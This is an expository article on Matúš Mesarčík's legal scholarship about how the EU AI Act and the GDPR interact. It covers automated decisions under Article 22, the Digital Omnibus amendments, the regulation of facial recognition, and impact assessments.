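# Matúš Mesarčík on AI Regulation and the GDPR

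## The two laws and Mesarčík's starting point

Matúš Mesarčík is a Slovak legal scholar who writes on data protection and AI regulation in the European Union. He studied law at Comenius University in Bratislava, took a master's degree in law and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and completed a doctorate in administrative law in Bratislava in 2020. He has taught at Comenius since then, as an associate professor since 2025, according to Comenius University Bratislava's *Research/art/teacher profile of a person*. He is also deputy director of the law faculty's institute for information technology and intellectual property law and, according to a speaker biography, ITAPA's *Matúš Mesarčík*, Slovakia's only member of the AI Advisory Forum, which advises the EU on artificial intelligence. He also works at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a research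 institute in Bratislava. Its staff profile, KInIT's *Matúš Mesarčík*, credits him with Slovakia's first university textbooks on both data protection and AI regulation. He belongs to the expert group behind the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that develop large AI models. All five works that the university lists as his most significant have co-authors, so the positions he takes in print are usually shared.

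His research since 2021 deals largely with two EU laws, which differ in age, in purpose and in the people they bind.

### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) dates from 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It gives effect to Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to the protection of data about them. Under that article, anyone who processes such data needs the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law, and an independent authority must check compliance.

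Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, viewing histories and the score an algorithm assigns to a job applicant. An employer that replaces names with codes but keeps the key still holds personal data. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation. Processing covers almost anything done with the data, from collection to deletion, so it includes training a model on old job applications and running the model on a new application.

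Most duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. Article 5 lays down the principles that the controller must follow:

- Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. Lawfulness requires, among other things, a lawful basis, meaning one of the six grounds in Article 6.
- Purpose limitation ties the data to the purposes for which the controller collected them, or to compatible ones.
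- Data minimisation restricts the controller to the data that those purposes require.
- The controller must keep the data accurate, hold them in identifiable form no longer than the purposes require, and protect them against loss and unauthorised access.
- Accountability means that the controller must be able to demonstrate all of this.

None of these principles mentions artificial intelligence. They apply to paper filing systems as well as language models, and much of the legal work on AI and the GDPR involves deciding what they require of AI systems. The GDPR adds more specific rules, including Article 9's ban on processing special-category data (such as health, ethnic origin or beliefs) unless an exception applies, and Article 22 on solely automated decisions.

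Every member state has at least one independent data protection authority. It hears complaints and investigates, and it can order a controller to stop processing personal data and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, a training chapter for data protection professionals, describes how the Italian authority opened proceedings against the suppliers of ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

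### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is modelled on product safety law, the kind that governs toys and medical devices. Unlike the GDPR, which regulates what people do with data, it regulates the technology they use. A company must check its system against the Act's requirements before selling it, keep documentation, and monitor how the system performs afterwards. The company usually carries out the initial check, called a conformity assessment, itself. Only some systems need outside certification, including certain biometric ones and products that already need it under other laws. Market surveillance authorities can demand corrections or order a recall.

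The AI Act applies mainly to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them under their own authority. A firm that commissions software from others and sells it under its own brand is also a provider. A deployer can become a provider by changing what a system is used for. In an example from the training chapter, an online marketplace turns a customer service chatbot it bought into a tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Because this is a high-risk use that the original supplier did not foresee, the marketplace becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties.

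How much the Act demands depends mainly on the purpose of the system:

- Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, such as manipulating people into harmful decisions.
- High-risk AI systems carry the bulk of the duties. One group consists of systems used in the areas that Annex III lists, among them hiring, education and credit scoring. The other consists of products, or safety components of products, that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. A system in an Annex III area can escape the label if it poses no significant risk of harm.
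- Certain other systems, chatbots for instance, carry duties of transparency. People must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine.
- For everything else the Act adds very little and leaves the risks to existing law, including the GDPR.

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose to classify. Their providers must document the models and respect copyright law. If a model is powerful enough, its provider must also manage "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is powerful enough if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

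Both laws address risk, but the AI Act does so more narrowly. Its lawmakers sorted systems into classes in advance, and a provider's duties mostly concern risks that technical design or technical information can reduce. The GDPR also requires organisational measures, such as limiting how many people may operate a system. The training chapter therefore concludes that a system can satisfy the AI Act's design requirements and still fall short of the GDPR.

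### One system under both laws

One of the chapter's hypothetical cases shows the overlap. A private hospital wants software that spots talent among its staff. It could feed the tool evaluation reports and recruitment data, and some managers would like to add new hires' social media pages. Because the tool can affect careers, it falls under the employment heading of Annex III and is high-risk. If the hospital buys the tool, the vendor is the provider and must carry out the conformity assessment, while the hospital is the deployer and must supervise its use.

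Under the GDPR the hospital is also the controller, since it decides why and how to evaluate people. It needs a lawful basis, it has to inform the staff, and it would struggle to reconcile the use of social media pages with data minimisation. It would probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it began, and Article 22 would apply if the tool rejected people without meaningful human involvement. A low risk classification under the AI Act does not reduce a system's GDPR duties. For a university chatbot that issues transcripts, the Act requires little more than a notice to students and some training for staff, and most of the legal duties come from data protection law.

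Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act, and the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. The hospital therefore still needs a lawful basis to process personal data, even if its vendor's conformity assessment is flawless.

The provision has two exceptions, one of which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote in July 2026. The other, Article 59, lets developers reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects inside regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by an authority. The rewritten exception concerns bias. To find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, somebody may need to know the applicants' ethnicity, which is special-category data. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process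 such data for this purpose. A new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models, where the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. Those who hold the sensitive data may not pass them to other parties and must delete them once the bias is corrected, if not sooner. The GDPR's own conditions still apply.

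Under Article 2(7), neither law overrides the other, but the article does not explain how to meet both sets of duties without doing the work twice, and it leaves two sets of authorities examining the same tool. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this overlap by letting public bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority, and by requiring the two to assist each other.

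### The Digital Omnibus and the dates that now apply

The July 2026 regulation is half of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission published in November 2025. The package would amend the GDPR, the AI Act, the Data Act and the rules on cookies to cut compliance costs for business. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Commission promoted it as saving €5 billion by 2029. The two halves have moved at very different speeds.

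The AI half, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), became law in eight months. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June, according to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026). The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, just before the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August. The stated reasons for postponing those rules were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first harmonised standard, on quality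 management, only in October 2026.

The dates are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and most prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement against providers of general-purpose models begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; generators already on the market before August must mark their output |
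| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the areas of Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under the product laws of Annex I |

The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, share enforcement of the AI Act, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

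The GDPR therefore binds the hospital today, while the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 and may not cover its tool even then. A system lawfully on the market before that date stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly, and the relevant date is when the first unit of the same type and model was sold. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. For some years, then, much of the regulation of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk will come from the GDPR.

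The GDPR may itself change, but the part of the omnibus that would amend it is far from adoption. The member states agreed their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presented it as simplification. They rejected the Commission's most contested idea, a new definition under which data that could identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that this would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would instead keep the present definition and clarify pseudonymisation. The member states were more accommodating on AI training. Their text would allow the use of sensitive data under new safeguards and clarify the lawful ground for processing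 personal data.

Rudl (2026) criticises the Council's position in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), an article on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org. The article describes the position as weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training. Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. On 17 November 2026, netzpolitik.org's coverage under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus* still referred to planned changes to the GDPR.

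### The article of January 2021

Only the GDPR existed when Mesarčík first wrote at length on this subject in an international journal. *The regulatory intersections between artificial intelligence, data protection and cyber security* (Andraško, Mesarčík and Hamuľák, 2021) examined the EU's strategic documents on AI. It was published in *AI & Society* on 2 January 2021, less than four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Jozef Andraško, the first author, contributed 34% of the work, and Mesarčík and Ondrej Hamuľák contributed 33% each, according to Andraško's Comenius University Bratislava profile.

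The article begins with terminology, then summarises and orders the main EU documents, with a focus on personal data and cybersecurity. The earliest EU text on AI in its notes is the European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. The notes also cite the Commission's 2018 communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, its Coordinated Plan from the same year, and the 2019 ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group, which advised the Commission. They then list several documents from February 2020, including the white paper on AI, a report on safety and liability, and the European strategy for data. None of these texts was binding law. They set out intentions, and the white paper led most directly to the draft AI Act.

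On data protection, the authors relate this material to existing law. They cite Article 8 of the Charter, the GDPR's rules on informing people about the use of their data, and its Article 9 on special-category data. They also list the seven requirements of the ethics guidelines, the third of which is "privacy and data governance". Their example of AI at work is Netflix, which collected data on what its users watched and preferred and used an algorithm to outline a potentially successful series. Such a use would probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class today, but the GDPR applies to it in full.

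The abstract says the article ends with recommendations for future research, and mentions no proposal for a new rule or a change to the GDPR. The article is best read as a survey of the field, written shortly before a draft of the AI Act was made public, so it cannot be treated as an assessment of that Act. It shows an early interest in how data protection, cybersecurity and AI regulation intersect.

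## 2021: automated decisions and the lessons of GDPR enforcement

The Commission presented the draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. KInIT responded with a position paper, *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament*, which its summary page dates to September. In it, Mesarčík and three colleagues welcomed a comprehensive law on AI and listed ten concerns about the draft. Mesarčík had worked as a privacy consultant in a law office. His co-authors were Sára Soľárová, who had just finished a thesis on deepfakes; Juraj Podroužek, a philosopher who works on AI ethics; and Mária Bieliková, who heads the institute and had sat on the High-Level Expert Group.

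Much of the paper is not about data protection. The authors wanted a tighter definition of AI and a high-risk list that included transport, environmental uses, deepfakes, and social media systems that profit from spreading disinformation. They opposed a general ban on remote biometrics and asked for a binding ethical assessment. They drew on experience with the GDPR mainly when discussing automated decisions, fines on public bodies, and supervision at EU level.

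### How Article 22 works

Article 22(1) GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. It applies when three conditions hold:

1. Somebody or something makes a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or economic situation.
3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

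The second condition causes the most trouble, because many organisations put a person somewhere in the process. In *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, Nizioł (2025) argues that a decision falls outside Article 22 only if a person has real influence over it. Software may suggest an outcome, but a person must make the final choice. Article 22 still applies if an employee approves every suggestion without reading it.

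Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three cases: where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special-category data. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Recital 71 adds a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals are not legally binding, and Article 22(3) does not mention this right. Articles 13 to 15 separately require controllers to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

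In 2021 lawyers still disagreed about whether Article 22(1) of the GDPR was a right to object or a prohibition. If it was a right to object, a company could automate its decisions until somebody objected. The word "right" supports this reading, as does the article's place in the chapter on individual rights. If it was a prohibition, an automated decision outside the three exceptions was unlawful from the start. The exceptions fit this reading better, since it would make little sense to require explicit consent for something a company could do until the person objected.

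### The case for a general transparency clause

Mesarčík and colleagues cited this dispute, through an article by the legal scholar Luca Tosoni, as evidence that the scope of Article 22 was still unclear after three years, but they did not take sides. They argued that in practice many controllers relied on the article not applying to them, so people did not always get the transparency the GDPR was meant to provide. The paper gives no figures or cases for this claim about controllers, which is best read as a practitioner's observation. The claim is plausible, because a company could argue that an employee had signed off the result or that a score was only an input to somebody else's decision.

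The authors thought the draft AI Act did too little to fill the gap. For most AI applications, it required only that people know they were dealing with AI, and its rules on synthetic content left out text. They proposed a "general clause" requiring transparency, with the details left to delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it. They chose this route because, as they admitted, researchers could not yet explain AI systems in general, and delegated acts could keep up with the state of the art. They did not draft the clause or say what a person refused a loan would be entitled to learn.

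### What later law changed

The Court of Justice of the EU has since settled much of the argument about scope. In *SCHUFA*, case C-634/21, a bank had refused a loan to somebody with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could withhold its reasoning by saying it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

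*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, though it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims that the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

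These judgments weaken the 2021 argument that Article 22 was too uncertain to rely on, and they do so by interpreting the GDPR, without any new clause in the AI Act. Controllers still have some room to avoid Article 22, because the Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and a controller can still argue that its staff exercise real judgment.

The final AI Act is narrower than the paper had proposed. In 2023 Parliament voted for general principles, including transparency, that would have covered all AI systems, but the final Act mentions such principles only in a recital. Its transparency article does now cover synthetic text, as the KInIT authors had asked. The main addition for people affected by decisions is Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant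 effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

Nizioł argues that Article 86 covers partly as well as fully automated decisions, and so reaches further than Article 22. She also reads it as protecting companies, which the GDPR does not. Her main worry is the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, because a deployer that successfully relies on it does not have to give an explanation. That exemption is never available for systems that profile people. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR's rules on explanation.

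The Digital Omnibus may change Article 22 again. The Commission's proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" with a list of the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. That would write the interpretation of Article 22 as a prohibition into the text. It would also loosen the contract exception, since a company could rely on it even if a human could have made the same decision. The GDPR part of the package is not yet law.

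### One loan application under both articles

This hypothetical example is not from Mesarčík's work. Jana applies to a bank for a loan of €8,000. A machine-learning system gives her a score of 540, and the bank normally refuses anyone below 550. What she can demand depends on how the bank uses the score.

| How the refusal comes about | Article 22 GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's software refuses her automatically | Applies. The bank needs one of the three exceptions and must provide safeguards | Adds little, because the GDPR already gives her an explanation |
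| A loan officer weighs the bank's own score against her payslips and is free to approve | Does not apply | Applies. The bank must explain what part the score played |
| An outside agency calculates the score and the bank almost always follows it | Applies to the agency, following *SCHUFA* | Uncertain, because the bank decides but the agency may be the system's deployer |

In the automatic case, the bank would probably rely on the contract exception or on Jana's explicit consent. She could then ask for human review of the refusal and point out that a missed phone bill in her file was an error. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a useful explanation might be that without the missed bill her score would have been 565.

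Article 86 gives her less. It entitles her to an explanation of how the system contributed to the officer's decision, but not to a fresh review. Credit scoring falls within Annex III, and because the system profiles her, the bank cannot claim the exemption for low-risk systems. She would still have to wait until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and a scoring system already on the market may stay outside them. Mesarčík and colleagues warned in 2021 of this "double-track effect" between old and new systems. They proposed that older systems should meet at least the duties that do not depend on how developers built them, such as reporting incidents, but the legislature kept their general exemption.

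### Fines on public bodies

The GDPR lets each member state decide whether, and how far, its data protection authority may fine public bodies. The draft AI Act contained a similar clause. Mesarčík and colleagues reported that 21 member states had used the GDPR option to exclude or alter such fines, and expected many to do the same under the AI Act. They took the number from a law firm's guide to national implementation. The number includes both countries that ruled out fines and countries that only changed the rules, so it does not show how many public bodies were immune.

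Comenius University Bratislava lists Mesarčík as principal investigator of an earlier project, in 2019–2020, on the liability of public authorities in data protection. The fellowship that funded it also took him to Vienna. The position paper offers three arguments against special treatment for public bodies. First, the AI Act binds providers whether they are public or private. Second, public bodies run essential services, so their use of AI carries a greater risk to fundamental rights. Third, although a public body pays its fine out of public money, taxpayers are entitled to know that it broke the law and to respond by democratic means. KInIT's account of the paper adds that the same rules should bind citizens and authorities.

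The argument about taxpayers is the weakest of these, because an authority could inform the public just as well by publishing a reprimand. The case for fines has to rest on deterrence, which the paper does not examine. It accepts that some legal systems do not allow such fines, and recommends only that the exception be as narrow as possible.

The final AI Act kept the exception. Article 99(8) lets each member state determine "to what extent" fines may apply to public bodies, where the draft had said "whether and to what extent". Dropping "whether" suggests that some fines should be possible, but the Act sets no minimum. Article 100 lets the European Data Protection Supervisor fine the EU's own institutions directly.

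### A stronger EU supervisor

Under the draft, national authorities would have done most of the supervising, with a European Artificial Intelligence Board to advise them. Mesarčík and colleagues doubted this would work for large systems such as those on social media, partly because some member states lacked the money and staff. They called for an EU body that would guide national authorities for a limited time and hear appeals in cases about large-scale AI.

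Their precedent was the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities and shows that an EU body can bind national regulators. It is a poor model for appeals, however, because it settles disputes between authorities and does not hear appeals from companies or individuals against the authorities' decisions.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partly centralised enforcement. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has exclusive power to enforce the rules on providers of general-purpose models and can fine them. National authorities remain mostly responsible for high-risk systems, and the AI Board still only advises and coordinates. The nearest thing to an appeal is the safeguard procedure in Article 81. If a member state objects to another's measure against an AI system, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

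### Enforcement in Slovakia and the eKasa ruling

Mesarčík returned to enforcement in 2024, in an article on the Slovak experience with the GDPR in *International Data Privacy Law*. Laura Bachňáková Rózenfeldová, Pavol Sokol and Regina Hučková wrote most of it. Comenius University Bratislava puts Mesarčík's share at 15%, so the article is weaker evidence of his own positions than the KInIT paper. The law firm CMS (2025) reports that Slovakia allows fines on public bodies, and describes Slovak GDPR fines as comparatively low and their publication as limited. The data protection authority's inspection plan for 2026 includes risks from new technologies, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Slovakia*.

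Thirty-three members of parliament challenged the law on eKasa, the automated system through which Slovak shops send every receipt to the tax administration in real time. The Constitutional Court (Ústavný súd Slovenskej republiky) ruled on the case, PL. ÚS 25/2019, on 10 November 2021 (*Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky*, 2021). It struck down the collection of a buyer's identifier because the state could not name a concrete purpose for it.

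The Court also examined how the tax administration used the receipts. Analysts combined them with other databases, and a system rated businesses by risk to help staff choose whom to inspect. The Court held that the administration could not use eKasa data in this way because no statute provided for it. The Court found that the automated rating of a person interferes with the right to control information about oneself, even if employees make the final choice. A future law would have to provide transparency, protection for individuals and independent collective supervision, before and after the system comes into use.

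The ruling therefore reaches well beyond Article 22, which the Court treated as only a partial safeguard. A commentary from the University of Antwerp calls the article's restriction to "solely" automated decisions a major pitfall and welcomes the Court's inclusion of systems that only assist officials. The Court closed much of the gap that the KInIT authors had described two months earlier, though only for Slovak public authorities and on the basis of the Slovak constitution.

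In paragraph 128 of the same ruling, on the dangers of poorly supervised automated assessment, the Court cites page 108 of a 2020 textbook on technology law by Martin Husovec, Mesarčík and Jozef Andraško. The citation supports one example, the algorithm that adjusted British school-leaving grades in 2020, and gives no sign that the Court took its legal reasoning from the book. *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling*, an English summary on Husovec's website, stresses that parliament must authorise such systems and that managers cannot introduce them on their own.

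The tax administration told the Court that it had never carried out a data protection impact assessment for eKasa, although the judges found that the GDPR clearly required one. Slovak tax practice still includes automated rating. Novotná, Adamová and Maslen (2026), in *Zodpovednosť verejnej správy za nasadenie umelej inteligencie* ("The responsibility of public administration for deploying AI"), describe a separate risk system that automatically scores individual taxpayers and helps select whom to audit.

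## 2021 to 2026: facial recognition and impact assessments

On most subjects the 2021 position paper asked for stricter rules than the Commission had proposed, but not on remote biometrics, the identification of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The draft AI Act would have stopped the police from using such systems live in public spaces, with some exceptions, and classed other uses as high-risk. Several campaign groups and the EU's data protection bodies wanted a general ban. Mesarčík and colleagues thought a ban would waste an opportunity, and cited security at airports and sports events as useful applications.

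They argued that existing law, particularly the GDPR, could already address many of the concerns, so long as an operator had a legitimate purpose and set a retention period for the data. They thought the AI Act's high-risk rules could address the rest. They compared remote biometrics to using an identity card at an entrance that keeps a log. The comparison fails on the point that worries opponents most, because a camera can match a face without the person noticing, whereas somebody who shows a card knows about the check and can turn back.

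### Open and semi-open spaces

The same four authors developed the argument a year later with Adrián Gavorník, an ethics specialist at KInIT. In *Reconsidering the regulation of facial recognition in public spaces*, Solarova, Podroužek and colleagues (2022) objected that the draft AI Act put streets, airports and office buildings into one category of public space. They proposed dividing this category. Anyone can enter an open public space, such as a street or square. A semi-open space has some control over access, and visitors may expect an identity check.

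They compared four uses of facial recognition:

- Airport travellers already expect a check. The operator could delete their data after take-off and offer a manual alternative, which would have to be equally reliable so that nobody looked suspicious for choosing it.
- An office has a fairly stable set of staff. It could open a second entrance for people who refuse recognition, and immediately erase the data of anyone it turns away.
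- A stadium could look for people blacklisted for violence, keep other visitors' data only briefly, and have staff correct false matches.
- On a street nobody expects recognition, the crowd changes constantly and a second entrance is unrealistic. In Cologne, where a system analysed thousands of people a day, less than 0.1% of the recordings had any value as evidence.

The authors rated the main countermeasures "good" for the first three places. For streets, they rated two of them, informing people in advance and offering another way in, "poor". They rated limits on storage "good" everywhere.

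These ratings are the authors' own judgement, and the one for stadiums is hard to accept. A blacklisted fan would use the entrance without cameras. The authors say that an opt-out on streets would defeat the system's purpose, but they do not raise this problem for stadiums. Staff could check names at the second entrance, but then they could do the same at every entrance instead of using cameras.

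The authors accept that a prohibition is reasonable when no countermeasure can balance a technology's risks. By their own ratings, facial recognition on open streets comes close to meeting that condition, so the paper makes a better case for a narrow ban than for no ban. The authors also disclose that Innovatrics, which develops facial recognition, is a partner of KInIT.

### What Article 5 settled

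In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the draft AI Act. They called for a general ban on anyone using AI to automatically recognise human features, including faces, gait and voice, in publicly accessible spaces. They were concerned about the loss of anonymity in public, and considered the problem of properly informing passers-by unsolved. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute argues that procedural safeguards like those in the GDPR cannot control the technology.

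The two sides disagree about where the harm lies. A defined purpose and a short retention period help a great deal if the harm lies in what operators later do with the data, but deleting the data the same evening helps much less if people change their behaviour because cameras can identify them. Solarova and colleagues recognise this "chilling effect", and say that on streets it could discourage people from joining protests. They also rely on explicit consent as a safeguard, but according to *Facial recognition technology*, valid consent is difficult to obtain in public or private places.

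Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, rejected the general ban. The police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless they strictly need it for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
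- to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally authorise it in advance. The Act also bans building face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage. In a working paper, Zulehner (2024) notes that most other facial recognition is high-risk and stresses that there is no outright ban.

The result is close to the structure Mesarčík and colleagues wanted in 2021, but it does not adopt the distinction between open and semi-open spaces. The Act's definition of a publicly accessible space includes places that require a ticket, so a stadium counts just as a street does. The definition excludes border control areas and staff-only offices.

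Data protection law also limits the technology more than the Act's risk classes suggest. Outside law enforcement, Article 9 GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. According to a recital of the AI Act, national authorities have already banned some remote biometric systems on this basis. The 2021 argument that existing law could deal with many of the concerns was therefore partly right, although the law sometimes does so by prohibiting the system. Police use comes mainly under the separate Law Enforcement Directive. Solarova and colleagues describe it as more flexible than the GDPR on purpose limitation and data minimisation, though it allows biometric identification only where strictly necessary.

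### The DPIA and the conformity assessment

An organisation that wants to use facial recognition lawfully has to assess it first. Under Article 35 GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The article names three cases that always require one:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
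- large-scale processing of special-category data or criminal records;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

Facial recognition at the gates of a large stadium would probably meet the last two descriptions.

The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures against those risks. The controller must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, ask the people affected for their views. If the planned measures would still leave a high risk, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The authority has eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can prohibit the processing.

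The AI system's provider is responsible for the conformity assessment. In the usual internal procedure, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act and that the technical documentation shows the AI system meets the requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

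Providers of biometric systems may use the internal procedure only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent common specifications. Otherwise, an outside certifier, called a notified body, must examine the system. A facial recognition company therefore needs a notified body if those standards or specifications do not yet exist.

A stadium could buy a certified system and still be unable to justify using it, because the provider's assessment covers the product and its intended purpose, while the DPIA must cover the particular gates where the system is used and the people who pass through them.

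### Ethical review inside the legal assessments

In 2021 Mesarčík and colleagues pointed out that the draft AI Act mentioned ethics only in its non-binding recitals. They proposed adding a duty to assess ethical risk to the conformity assessment in Article 43. They also wanted the recitals to recognise the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire from the High-Level Expert Group. The legislature did not adopt the duty. The final Act refers to the group's ethics guidelines in its recitals and lets companies apply them through voluntary codes of conduct.

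The later papers claim more modestly that an ethical review already fits the assessments the law requires. In *On defense of “ethification” of law*, Mesarčík, Podroužek and Gavorník (2023) define ethification as the proliferation of moral principles and values in legal discourse, whether in research, in the governance of innovation or in enforceable rules for industry. They argue that ethics can improve regulatory compliance, even though the two may seem remote from each other. Organisations often adopt new technology without considering ethics, and the authors think that both the organisations and society miss something of value as a result. An ethics-based assessment is consistent with what the GDPR requires of a DPIA and what the draft AI Act required of a conformity assessment. The authors chose facial recognition as their example because both assessments would be compulsory for it.

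Their review has three parts, which were already set out in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, 2022), a paper Mesarčík co-authored. That paper starts from the weaknesses of ALTAI. The list has more than a hundred questions, but teams that answer them get general advice, such as "establish mechanisms to ensure fairness".

The first addition is a stakeholder analysis, in which the team lists the people who design, use or manage the system, and then those it affects less directly. The team charts each group by how much the system could help or harm them and how aware they are of these effects. The chart makes it easier to spot people who face serious effects without knowing it. The analysis also helps a controller decide whose views to seek for the DPIA under the GDPR.

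The second is a map of data flows, which shows where data come from, how they move through the system and who receives them. A DPIA already requires a systematic description of the processing, and the ethical version also covers whether a source is appropriate. Gavornik and colleagues observe that a few years ago people may have accepted the collection of public data from the internet, but they may object to it now.

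Finally, the team records each risk in a matrix with its likelihood, its impact, the people most affected and a countermeasure. The paper gives part of a matrix for a facial recognition system:

| Risk | Likelihood (1–5) | Impact (1–5) | Type of action | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot avoid recognition | 5 | 4 | Influence | Guidelines for the firms that install the system, such as providing separate entrances |
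| People do not know why the system is there | 4 | 4 | Act | Information before they enter the area |
| Operators trust the system too much | 4 | 3 | Influence | Training on difficult cases and guidelines on accuracy |

Such a review can identify risks that other assessments might overlook. In the first row, the developer considers forced recognition the most likely risk on the list but can only influence the outcome, presumably because someone else runs the entrance. A provider could easily treat this as the customer's problem in its conformity assessment, and the customer may not think of it until after installing the cameras. The third row concerns operators' habits of judgement, which a DPIA focused on security and storage might miss.

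A careful DPIA should find these risks too, since the GDPR requires an assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms generally, not only to their privacy. The ethical review therefore adds more when organisations carry out their DPIAs narrowly. Gavornik and colleagues base their view on assessments they have run with AI teams, and they do not compare projects with and without an ethical review.

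They also make the two legal procedures look more alike than they are. Their summary of the internal conformity assessment includes a step on risks to the rights of data subjects, the people whose data are processed. The draft's Annex VI had no such step, and the summary's wording matches the third element of a DPIA. A conformity assessment covers risks to fundamental rights indirectly, through the requirement that the provider have a risk management system.

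### The criticism of ethification

The word "ethification" comes from a more critical literature. *The ‘Ethification’ of ICT Governance* (Van Dijk, Casiraghi and Gutwirth, 2021) examines the European Commission's growing use of ethics to govern information technology, especially AI. It considers the benefits and drawbacks of this approach and its effect on the relationship between law, technology and politics in democratic constitutional states. *Law, morality and digital ethics* (Van Dijk and Casiraghi, 2025) has a chapter on whether ethical rule-making goes beyond the rule of law. The question matters because an appointed expert group can write ethics guidelines without the parliamentary debate and court review that apply to statutes.

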